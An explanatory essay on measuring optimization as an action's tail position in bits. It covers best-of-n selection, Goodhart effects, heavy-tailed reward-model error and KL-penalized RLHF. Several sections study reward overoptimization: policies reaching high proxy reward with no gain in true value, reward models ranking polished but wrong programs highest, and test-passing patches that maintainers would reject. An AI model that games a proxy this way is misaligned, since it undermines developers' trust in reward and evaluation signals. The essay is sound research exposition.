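# How the choice of scoring function changes where an action falls in the tail

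## Actions, scores and positions in the tail

The tail position of an action measures how rarely a randomly chosen action would do as well. Researchers in AI safety care about it because a system that pursues a goal very hard should take actions that random choice would almost never produce, and hard pursuit of a slightly wrong goal is a long-standing worry in the field. The measure has four parts. A *policy* is a system, such as a trained language model, that chooses actions in situations, possibly at random. An *action* is one thing the policy does in one situation, such as giving an answer, writing a code patch or making a move in a game. The *reference distribution* is a probability distribution over actions that defines what counts as ordinary. It is often the output distribution of the same language model before a final round of training. A *score* is a function that ranks the possible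 actions in a situation by giving each one a number.

Write $s$ for the score and $a$ for the action that the policy took. Its tail position is the probability that an action $a'$ drawn from the reference distribution scores at least as high:

$$p_s(a) = \Pr_{a' \sim \text{ref}}\left[\,s(a') \ge s(a)\,\right]$$

These probabilities get small quickly, so they are easier to express in bits, as minus their base-2 logarithm. A one-in-two position is 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 position is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of reference actions that score at least as well. The subscript $s$ shows that an action's tail position depends on the chosen score. Even with the reference distribution fixed, a different score can give the same action a very different position.

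### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The measure goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed in *Optimization* (2008) that almost every way of arranging the atoms of a Toyota Corolla gives something worse than a Corolla. To quantify this, he divided the total size of all states that rank at least as high as the one achieved by the size of the whole space. By this measure, an optimizer that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that is one in a million.

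In a follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky explained that the measurement needs two inputs: the preference ordering of the agent or process, and a measure over the space of outcomes, which can be a plain count if the space is finite. For a mind whose preferences nobody knows, he proposed inferring the ordering from part of the evidence. He also described a version for plans, in which an observer who knows a plan's likely consequences and has a utility function asks how improbably high the plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. Tail position follows that version but replaces plans with actions and the utility function with any score.

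*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) replaced the earlier count of outcomes with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did not act or took some default action. The number of bits is then the negative base-2 logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. With eight equally likely outcomes, the second best gets $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits.

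A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared this measure to the p-value in statistics and to its associated fallacy. If every possible optimizer would exert at least 100 bits of optimization, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right, because bits measure how rare an action is under the reference distribution. Inferring the probability that something was optimizing requires a further assumption about what optimizers do.

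### Sixteen patches and three scores

In a made-up example, a coding model has to fix a bug, and the reference distribution assigns probability 1/16 to each of sixteen patches, A to P. The trained policy submits patch F. Three scores are available: the output of the reward model used in training (a network trained on preferences to score responses), a rating out of 100 from a reviewer not involved in the training, and the number of lines changed, where fewer is better because an observer suspects that the policy optimizes for short patches.

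| Patch | Reward model | Reviewer | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 91 | 12 |
| B | 5.1 | 62 | 3 |
| C | 8.8 | 55 | 41 |
| D | 6.9 | 90 | 9 |
| E | 3.2 | 38 | 5 |
| **F** | **8.9** | **88** | **17** |
| G | 6.1 | 71 | 22 |
| H | 4.7 | 45 | 7 |
| I | 7.9 | 89 | 26 |
| J | 2.5 | 20 | 2 |
| K | 5.8 | 66 | 30 |
| L | 8.1 | 74 | 19 |
| M | 4.0 | 33 | 58 |
| N | 6.5 | 59 | 14 |
| O | 7.1 | 80 | 35 |
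| P | 3.6 | 27 | 73 |

The reward model gives patch F 8.9, the highest score of the 16 patches, so F's tail position is 1/16, or 4 bits. The reviewer scores three patches (A, D and I) above F, which puts it 4th, at 4/16, or 2 bits. Seven patches are shorter than F, so on length it ranks 8th, near the middle, at 8/16, or 1 bit. Patch J's position varies even more across the three scores. It gets 4 bits on length but comes last on the other two, where it gets 0 bits.

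Submitting F because the reward model ranks it first is an example of *best-of-n*, which draws n actions from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two actions tie, and an action beats a share $C$ of the reference distribution, best-of-n multiplies that action's probability by $n\,C^{\,n-1}$. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) rederives this formula from earlier work. At n = 16, an action at the very top becomes sixteen times as likely, and a median action becomes about two thousand times less likely.

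Software engineers choose among patches in this way, and the score they use matters. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) drew sixteen candidate patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and ranked the same candidates by five scores. With patches from the model Qwen3-32B, a random pick passed the benchmark's hidden tests 22.6% of the time. The pass rate was 33.2% for the patch ranked highest by similarity to the other candidates and 40.6% for the patch ranked highest by a checklist written for the repository. At least one of the sixteen patches would have passed for 51.4% of the problems. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same design with eight stored patches per task, so any difference between two runs comes from the selection rule and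 not from new candidates.

In such experiments, the sixteen patches are a sample from the endlessly many that the model could write, so 1/16 is only an estimate. Few samples land far out in the tail. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference samples per prompt, and their error bound guarantees, at 95% confidence, that every estimated rank is within about 0.14 of the true one. The ranks of a 3-bit action (1/8) and a 10-bit action (1/1024) differ by less than that. The typical error that far out is much smaller than the bound, but a sample of 100 will still usually contain nothing that beats either a 10-bit or a 15-bit action. Telling those two apart takes many thousands of draws or a mathematical model of the tail.

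### Rescaling, reordering and ties

The calculation for F did not use the size of the rewards. Let $m$ be any strictly increasing function, such as doubling or raising 2 to the given power. Then $m(s(a')) \ge m(s(a))$ exactly when $s(a') \ge s(a)$. Applying $m$ to the scores therefore doesn't change which reference actions do at least as well as $a$, so the probability of that set and the number of bits stay the same. Balashankar and colleagues prove the matching result for what they call the calibrated reward, the share of reference responses that a given response beats, with ties counted as half.

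An action's tail position depends only on how the scores order the actions, which is useful when the scores' numerical values mean little. Developers usually fit reward models to human choices between pairs of answers. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that there is any meaningful true reward in that setting beyond the ordering that the comparisons imply. Some patch selectors produce no numbers. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods that compare candidates in small tournaments, which removes the need to calibrate a scale. Tail position can still be determined from the ordering that the tournaments produce.

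Changing the order of the actions can change their positions. If the reward model had ranked C above F, F would fall from 4 bits to 3 and C would rise from 3 to 4, while J would stay at 0. An action's position changes only when reference actions cross its level. If every action has some probability and there are no ties, any reordering moves at least one action, because the action that held the highest rank where the two orderings differ now has more actions above it.

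Ties come from transformations that are increasing but not strictly increasing, most commonly a pass mark. Suppose a test suite replaces the reviewer's ratings, and only patches A, D, F and I pass. A quarter of the reference distribution passes, so each passing patch has a tail position of 1/4, or exactly 2 bits, regardless of its quality. Patches A and F had 4 and 2 bits on the ratings, so the change lowers only A's result. No patch can get more than 2 bits on this score. (The half-count convention for ties would give each passing patch a position of 1/8, or 3 bits, so the result depends on which convention a paper uses.) In the Qwen3-32B experiment, the pooled pass rate of 22.6% corresponds to a ceiling of about 2.1 bits, though the ceiling on each problem depends on its difficulty.

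Patches that tie because they all pass the automated tests can still differ a lot in quality. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 AI-written patches. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency. A graded score can distinguish some of these patches. Raghavendra and colleagues took patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on their checklist, and had a language model judge the objections to them. It classed 54% of the objections as substantive, mostly missed root causes and missed edge cases. The other 46% included redundant or over-specified demands, so a finer score breaks ties partly with noise.

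### What rank throws away

Rank doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are. MacDermott and Oldenziel object that coming second out of three should count for more if second is almost as good as first and far better than third, and for less if it barely beats third. In the table, F is three points behind the reviewer's favourite and eight ahead of the next patch down. If the reviewer had given it 81, well behind the leaders, it would still be 4th and still have 2 bits. On the reward model, F and C are 0.1 apart in score but differ by a whole bit, as much as 8th place and 16th.

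The loss matters most when someone averages bits over many choices. MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, give an example with three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores $-\log_2(2/3) \approx 0.58$ bits. An agent that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome the other half has an expected utility of 2 but averages about 0.79 bits.

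A repair is hard to find. Their first attempt measured the share of default expected utility, above the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It failed because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability could push the measure as low as they liked. They then listed six formal requirements, including continuity and independence from the units of utility, and proved that any measure that meets all six is just expected utility on some choice of scale. Another researcher, Alex Altair, has argued that optimization is just movement up an ordering, in which case the missing distances are not part of it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues against this view on the ground that an ordering alone often does not determine which of two gambles is better.

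Rank has the advantage of putting different scores in a common unit. A reward of 8.9 and a length of 17 lines cannot be compared directly, but ranks of 4 bits and 1 bit can. It is probably sensible to compare ranks first, then check the differences in raw score wherever several actions score close together at the top.

### Maximizers and satisficers

A *maximizer* is a policy that picks the highest-scoring action it can find. A *satisficer* accepts any action above some threshold score, an idea usually credited to Herbert Simon's 1955 article on rational choice. The difference matters when the score leaves something out. Jessica Taylor, in an abstract reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), imagines a maximizer that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A satisficer with a modest target would have less reason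 to use strategies that cause one.

Tail position seems to offer a way to distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer by observing their actions. A satisficer that draws from the reference distribution until it finds a patch in the top quarter of the sixteen will submit the top patch one time in four. A maximizer that can see all sixteen will submit it every time. A single first place is therefore weak evidence of maximizing, but a satisficer would submit the top patch in all of ten independent situations only about once in a million runs.

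An action's rank still does not always show whether the agent was satisficing or maximizing. A satisficer with a very high threshold behaves like a maximizer, and a maximizer that looks at only a few candidates will often choose an action of about the same rank as a satisficer would. *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker, 2016) separates two motives that produce the same middling choice, and therefore the same rank. An agent may aim at the best and settle for less because of some countervailing consideration, or it may reject the better option because it only wants something good enough.

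Whether patch F looks like a maximizer's choice depends on the scoring function. F has the highest reward-model score, so a maximizer of that score would submit it. By the reviewer's ratings, F is the lowest-rated patch that a top-quarter satisficer would accept, and its length is unremarkable. This is the basis for the claim that nobody can test for maximization without knowing what is being maximized.

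The table's columns show three kinds of score that an observer might use. A *training proxy* is the reward that developers used to train the policy or select its actions, as a stand-in for what they want. A *held-out evaluator* is a score that was not used in training or selection, such as the larger judge model that Balashankar and colleagues used to grade policies they had trained against a smaller reward model. A *guessed objective* is an observer's guess at the score the policy is pursuing, and it can be wrong.

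## What a high rank on one score says about the rank on another

Patch F has 4 bits on the reward model and 2 bits on the reviewer's ratings, and the definition of tail position doesn't require the two values to be related. Another score can rank the sixteen patches in any order, so F's position on it can be anything from 4 bits to 0. If that score is unrelated to the reward model, F is equally likely to land in any of the sixteen places and has only a one in sixteen chance of getting 4 bits again.

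Two scores can agree on almost every pair of actions and still rank the top action very differently. If we rank 1,000 actions and then move the best one to the bottom, leaving the other 999 in the same order, the two orderings agree on 99.8% of all pairs, and the correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.994. But the moved action goes from about 10 bits to 0. Any claim about where a top action on one score lands on another therefore needs an assumption about how the two scores vary together, particularly at the top.

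### Two normally distributed scores

The easiest assumption to work with is that the two scores are jointly normal over the reference distribution, so each follows a bell curve and a single correlation $r$ describes the link between them. Suppose this holds for the reward model's scores and the reviewer's ratings, and that best-of-n keeps the patch the reward model ranks highest out of 1,000.

For the largest of $n$ normal draws, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give an average of about $(0.2069 \ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations above the mean. At $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to 3.24, and their companion formula gives the largest draw a standard deviation of 0.35. A score 3.24 standard deviations up has 10.7 bits. (The winner's average tail position is 1 in 1,001, or 10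 bits. The small gap comes from averaging scores instead of probabilities.)

The same patch averages $r \times 3.24$ standard deviations on the reviewer's ratings. To see why, measure both scores in standard deviations and write the rating as

$$y = r x + \sqrt{1-r^2}\; z$$

where $x$ is the reward model's score and $z$ is everything else that affects the rating, with mean 0 and no dependence on $x$. Selecting for a high $x$ does nothing to $z$, so only the $r x$ part goes up.

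| Correlation $r$ | Winner's average rating, in standard deviations | Bits at that average | Bits for the middle 80% of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 9.1 | about 6 to 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 4.3 | about 2 to 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 2.0 | about 0.5 to 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | about 0.2 to 3 |

The third column gives the position of the average, and individual winners vary widely around it. At a correlation of 0.5, about one winner in thirty is below average on the reviewer's ratings, even though it beat 999 others on the reward model. At 0.2, it is one in four. So a single action that sits 10 bits out on the reward model and 2 bits out on the ratings is weak evidence about the correlation between the two scores, and estimating it would take many actions.

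A high score on the reward model predicts a less extreme score on the ratings, and the drop is proportionally larger in bits than in standard deviations. The tail probability of a normal distribution falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$, so bits grow roughly with the square of the distance from the mean. Far out in the tail, each extra bit on the reward model therefore adds only about $r^2$ bits on the ratings, or a quarter of a bit at a correlation of 0.5. A policy that somehow reached 40 bits on the reward model would average about 12 on the ratings.

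Statisticians call the rating paired with a given reward-model score its *concomitant*. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, worked out where the concomitant ranks among the ratings, and found that the large-sample results for normal scores need only small corrections even at modest sample sizes. Barakat (2004) cites an earlier result that, for normal variables, the concomitants of extreme values are with high probability not extreme.

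Gwern notes in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that, for any correlation below 1, the chance that the same action ranks first on both scores goes to zero as the number of sampled actions, $n$, grows. The page gives the limiting rate as $1/n$, which is right for uncorrelated scores, but the chance falls more slowly when the scores are positively correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$.

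### Why the tails come apart

The best-known informal account of this effect is *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an essay by the effective altruism writer Gregory Lewis. It starts with everyday cases. Height helps in basketball, yet many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and don't play in the NBA. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the best of their time.

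Lewis thinks hidden costs, such as very tall players losing agility, are probably common, but that the pattern is too widespread for each case to have its own explanation. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other and never do any harm. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 people are 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

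(One number in the essay needs correcting. *Why the tails come apart* says that with an R-squared of 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations up on a factor will average 2 up on the outcome. That holds for a *correlation* of 0.5, which is an R-squared of 0.25. With an R-squared of 0.5 the average would be 2.8.)

In AI safety the usual name for the effect is *regressional Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Regressional Goodhart is the one that needs nothing more than an imperfect correlation between a proxy and a goal, and the paper considers it the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high proxy score by the right amount.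 In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes actions out of the range where the correlation held in the first place. (The other two are causal and adversarial.)

Regressional Goodhart is disappointing but not dangerous by itself. Lewis points out that the action with the best estimate is still the best bet, even though it probably isn't the best action. In the normal model, the winner's average rating keeps rising as $n$ grows if $r$ is positive. Something else has to go wrong for an action to be extreme on the proxy and *worse* than a random one on the goal.

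### True value at each proxy quantile

In *Whether or Where?* (October 2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues dropped the normal assumption and asked when selecting harder on a proxy lowers true value. The proxy is the score used for selection. True value can be any other score, and in their experiments with language models it is whether an answer is correct.

Their main object is a curve, $Q(u)$, which gives the average true value of the actions at quantile $u$ of the proxy score. An action's quantile is the share of reference actions with a lower proxy score, so its tail position is $1-u$. For two normal scores, $Q(u)$ is $r$ times the normal quantile function, which keeps rising as $u$ approaches 1.

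Best-of-n mostly depends on that right-hand end. For the winner to be at quantile $u$, one of the $n$ draws has to land there and the other $n-1$ have to fall below it. This has density $n u^{n-1}$, the same factor by which best-of-n multiplies an action's probability. The winner's average true value is therefore

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The winner comes from the top 1% of the proxy about 4% of the time with $n = 4$, 47% with $n = 64$, and more than 99% with $n = 500$.

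The value of one more draw comes from a similar argument. The new draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, in which case the selected action jumps from one quantile to a higher one. The jump passes over a given $u$ if the first $n$ draws all fall below $u$ and the new one lands above it, which has probability $u^n(1-u)$. Adding up the changes in $Q$ along the way gives

$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

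The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is never negative, so an extra draw can lower the average only if $Q$ falls somewhere. The weight is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$, so a fall in $Q$ at the 99th percentile matters most when $n$ is around 100. Gui and colleagues also prove that $V_n$ never has more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to one peak and then falls, $V_n$ either does the same or falls from the start. In that case, it is safe to stop at the first $n$ where another draw doesn't help.

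A reward model can have a good overall correlation with the true score and still rank the top answers badly. Suppose it orders 99% of answers well but gets the top 1% badly wrong. Benchmarks often grade reward models on pairs of answers, and a random pair includes a top-1% answer only about 2% of the time. The defect can therefore lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, which is easy to miss. It would also have little effect on best-of-4 sampling, but best-of-500 would take nearly all of its answers from that top 1%.

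### How the tail of the error decides

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on the proxy's errors. Gui and colleagues first treat the case where the proxy score is a bounded true value plus an independent error. A very high proxy score then means either that the action is good and the error is large, or that the action is bad and the error is even larger. The effect on $Q$ depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

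In a made-up example, half of the reference actions are correct and have value 1, and half are wrong and have value 0. The proxy score is this value plus an error. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an action with a given proxy score is correct, and the table shows this probability for four kinds of error. The error has a scale of 1, except in the last column, where it has a scale of 2 for wrong actions.

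| Proxy score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian error, twice as wide for wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% | under 0.1% |

With Gaussian (normal) errors, each additional unit of error is less likely than the last. A wrong action needs one more unit of error than a correct one to reach the same score, and at high scores that extra unit becomes extremely unlikely. $Q$ rises slowly to the highest possible true value. When true value varies continuously up to its limit, the remaining gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

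A Laplace distribution falls off exponentially, so each extra unit of error reduces the probability density by the same factor, however large the error already is. Past a certain point, a higher score gives no more information. $Q$ levels off between the average and the maximum, and further sampling neither improves it nor makes it worse.

Student-t errors have *heavy tails*, meaning their probability falls off more slowly than any exponential. An error of 30 is barely less likely than one of 29, so a score of 30 is hardly any evidence for the correct action over the wrong one, and the probability of selecting the correct action gradually returns to 50%, the same as for a random action. Moderate selection helps but extreme selection doesn't, so there is a best $n$, which Gui and colleagues compute to be 11 for the Student-t column of the table.

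A higher correlation between proxy and true value delays the decline here but doesn't prevent it. In the simulations with very heavy tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best $n$ from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss between that peak and $n = 512$ from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. With 30 degrees of freedom, the errors are so nearly Gaussian that the average true value was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

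Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors with Gaussian ones causes the same eventual return to average, because nearly all of the extreme scores then come from the heavy-tailed errors. Testing up to some finite $n$ cannot rule this out, because for any curve that rises throughout the test, another curve matches it arbitrarily closely over the tested range and later falls back to average.

The last column of the table shows the worst case, even though every error is Gaussian and no heavy tails are involved. The proxy is noisier about wrong actions than about correct ones. Correct actions still lead at ordinary scores, but wrong ones overtake them at extreme scores, because the log-probability of a very high score $s$ contains a term for the width of the error that grows with $s^2$, while the term for true value grows only with $s$. Gui and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the selected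 actions concentrate at whichever level of true value has the widest errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random.

In a simulation where errors were widest for the worst actions, four of the six correlations tested produced a decline within 512 draws. In one of those four, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. So a proxy can do well on an ordinary accuracy benchmark and still lead hard selection to the worst actions available.

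Real errors might plausibly follow this pattern. For example, a reward model may score sound, conventional answers consistently but score strange ones, which are more often wrong, erratically. Whether real reward models do this is an empirical question.

### Tests on real candidate pools

Gui and colleagues mostly found that they don't, at least not in the range they could test. Their main data came from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four 2024 language models, on five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models had scored the responses, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, the researchers compared the share of correct answers among the four top-scored responses with the share among all 32.

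The top four were worse than average in only six combinations, all on the programming task, MBPP+. With the reward model Starling-7B, the top-ranked program of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. The drop was 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with the much larger Nemotron-340B. Eurus-7B did best at $n = 2$ and then lost 5.9 points by $n = 32$.

The wrong programs with the highest reward-model scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a docstring, and less likely to include examples or assertions. This comparison is only descriptive, so it doesn't show whether the high scores came from the reward models favoring presentation over substance.

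In a separate experiment, a Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy as $n$ grew. Tulu-3 8B did show one on the competition problems when it saw only the answers. Accuracy peaked at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 6 points at $n = 256$. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not reproduce the decline, so a change in the chat format may be partly responsible.

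These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but they don't show what happens at 15 or 20 bits into the tail, where a strongly optimized policy might operate. A pool of 32 responses reaches only 5 bits, and a pool of 256 reaches 8.

The PPE data did not show the hidden defect described by the theory either, in which a reward model ranks programs well overall but badly at the top. The six failing reward models were bad at ranking programs in general, putting between 39% and 54% of pairs in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. When Gui and colleagues used one half of the data to predict where a limit on $n$ would help in the other half, overall ranking accuracy worked about as well as their tail measurement. In the six bad cases, the limit recovered about 9 points of accuracy compared with best-of-32.

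On the programming task, the top-scored responses under Eurus-7B were 13 points better than average when Llama-3-8B had written the candidates and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. The relation between two scores at the top depends on the reference distribution as well as the scores, so it may not hold when the reference changes.

### Heavy-tailed error and small average shifts

Instead of using best-of-n, developers more often train the policy on the reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference distribution. KL divergence is the average, over actions sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the action divided by the reference's. Developers hope that a policy that stays close to the reference can't do much harm by exploiting errors in the reward. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when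 those errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet achieve no more true value than the reference.

Suppose that under the reference distribution the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. The average reward is then 2, and rewards above 1,000 are one-in-a-million events, about 20 bits into the tail. A policy that produces these rewards once in every 1,000 actions and otherwise copies the reference doubles the average reward to about 4. It makes them about 1,000 times more likely than the reference does, but only one action in 1,000 produces them, so its KL divergence is only about 0.001 × 10 bits, or a hundredth of a bit. Raising the threshold makes the divergence even smaller for the same gain. This doesn't work with light-tailed rewards, because extreme rewards are so rare that producing them even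 occasionally adds too much divergence.

This example is also a reason to look at tail positions one action at a time. One action in every thousand is at least 20 bits into the tail, even though the policy's divergence of a hundredth of a bit suggests that it hardly optimizes.

Kwa and colleagues studied a policy that picks at random among all actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which they note could model a satisficer. If the error is independent and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of true value, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to the reference average. If the independent error instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit. Gui and colleagues found the same dividing line for best-of-n, and their Laplace case, which gives a plateau, falls between the two theorems.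 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are *negatively* correlated among the actions with the highest proxy values.

The good cases depend heavily on error being independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues say that this seems not to hold in practice, and they give an example in which true value is normally distributed and only actions within one standard deviation of the average have any error. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from that middle group, so true value stops improving. They put its limit at the reference average. A direct calculation puts it one standard deviation higher, at the top edge of the group, but either way it stops improving. They suspect that some form of dependence explains why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*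 (2022) found true performance falling under heavy optimization even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

Their own evidence for light tails came largely from Starling-7B. Its scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, and a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found none high enough to change the conclusion. Yet Starling-7B is one of the six reward models that failed on Python programs. The two findings are compatible, partly because the prompts were different but mainly because the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the highest-scoring answers are good or bad. When Gui and colleagues used only the spread of the top scores to predict where a limit on $n$ would help, they did worse than chance. The predictions that worked all required knowing which answers were correct.

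## Ranking actions by the reward used in training

Training pushes a policy toward higher reward, which is a reason to rank the policy's actions by that reward. But training rarely optimizes only the score a reward model gives an answer, and a policy can score high without optimizing for that score.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of the KL-penalized training described above. With the starting model as the reference, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

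$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{ref})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is a weight that sets the price of moving away from the reference. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on this kind of objective, as *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes.

The best policy for this objective multiplies each action's reference probability by $\exp(r(a)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by showing that, for any policy, the objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from the policy above. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so every other policy does worse.

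Suppose the reward is standard normal under the reference distribution. Multiplying the bell curve $e^{-x^2/2}$ by $e^{x/\beta}$ gives, after normalization, the same curve shifted up by $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the average reward rises by one standard deviation. About 16% of reference actions do at least that well, so an action with the perfect optimizer's average reward is at 2.7 bits. About 16% of the optimizer's actions score below the reference average.

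| Penalty weight | Rise in average reward, in standard deviations | Bits at that average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 77 |

Past a certain point, pushing harder on the reward makes the policy worse at its actual objective. Moving the whole curve up by $\mu$ adds $\mu^2/2$ to the divergence, so with a weight of 1 the objective is $\mu - \mu^2/2$. This peaks at 0.5 when $\mu = 1$ and falls back to zero when $\mu = 2$, the same value as leaving the reference unchanged. An observer who ranks actions by reward would correctly call the policy at $\mu = 2$ the stronger optimizer of the reward, even though it does worse on the full objective.

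The table's weights assume a reward with a standard deviation of 1. Doubling every reward leaves each action's rank unchanged but has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty weight. So an observer must know the penalty weight relative to the spread of the rewards to tell whether 2.7 bits is moderate or the most the objective allows.

The direction of the divergence in the penalty also matters. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also analyzes a version that penalizes the divergence from the reference to the policy, instead of from the policy to the reference. When rewards are normally distributed, that version has no best policy, because moving a thousandth of the probability to ever higher rewards increases the average reward without limit while the added penalty stays small and bounded.

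Ranking actions by the full objective doesn't work, because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the action. PPO, a common training algorithm, rewards each sampled response with the reward model's score $r(a)$ minus a penalty, which for a whole response is $\beta \log(\pi(a)/\text{ref}(a))$. For the best policy, the log ratio is $r(a)/\beta - \log Z$, so subtracting the penalty leaves $\beta \log Z$ for every action. In the normal example with a penalty weight of 1, every action gets exactly 0.5, so all actions tie and have 0 bits.

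A better test would compare the policy's whole distribution of rewards with the one the formula predicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the best policy by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference and reweighting them by the exponential of their reward. An observer who knows $\beta$ could do the same and check whether the trained policy's positions match. A pool of that size reaches only 13 bits into the tail, which is not far enough for the last two rows of the table.

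### Winners of a selection

The penalty can make a perfect optimizer look moderate. Selection can have the opposite effect and make a policy look extreme on a score it does not optimize. The winner of best-of-1,000 is about 10 bits out on the score used to select it, whatever that score is. If someone assigns a random number to each of 1,000 patches and submits the patch with the largest number, that patch is about 10 bits out on the random numbers, even though they had no influence on the model that wrote it.

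A generator that writes 1,000 candidates and a selector that picks the highest-scoring one together count as a maximizer, but the winner's 10 bits mostly reflect the number of candidates. Similarly, if best-of-16 chose patch F, the patch gets 4 bits on the reward model because there were 16 candidates, and any other winner would have gotten the same.

To learn about the generator, an observer should rank draws that nobody selected. When there are no ties, actions from a policy identical to the reference average about 1.4 bits. If only winners are available, subtracting the bits due to selection is not quite right, because the bits from selection and from the policy don't simply add. With normal rewards, the best of sixteen reference draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the reference mean (4.7 bits). The best of sixteen from the policy with a penalty weight of 1 averages 2.77 (8.5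 bits), which is more than the 4.7 bits for selection plus the 2.7 bits for the policy's shift of one standard deviation. Comparing the policy's winners with winners of the same number of reference draws is cleaner.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Training on a reward is a kind of selection, spread over many updates, so an action's high rank on the training reward may again be weak evidence of what the policy pursues. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the training methods he had in mind, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The policy doesn't need to observe the reward or have any concept of it. A coding policy might learn to read the error message first because doing so tended to precede passing tests. Its patches would then rank high on the training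 reward, just as they would if the policy were trying to get reward.

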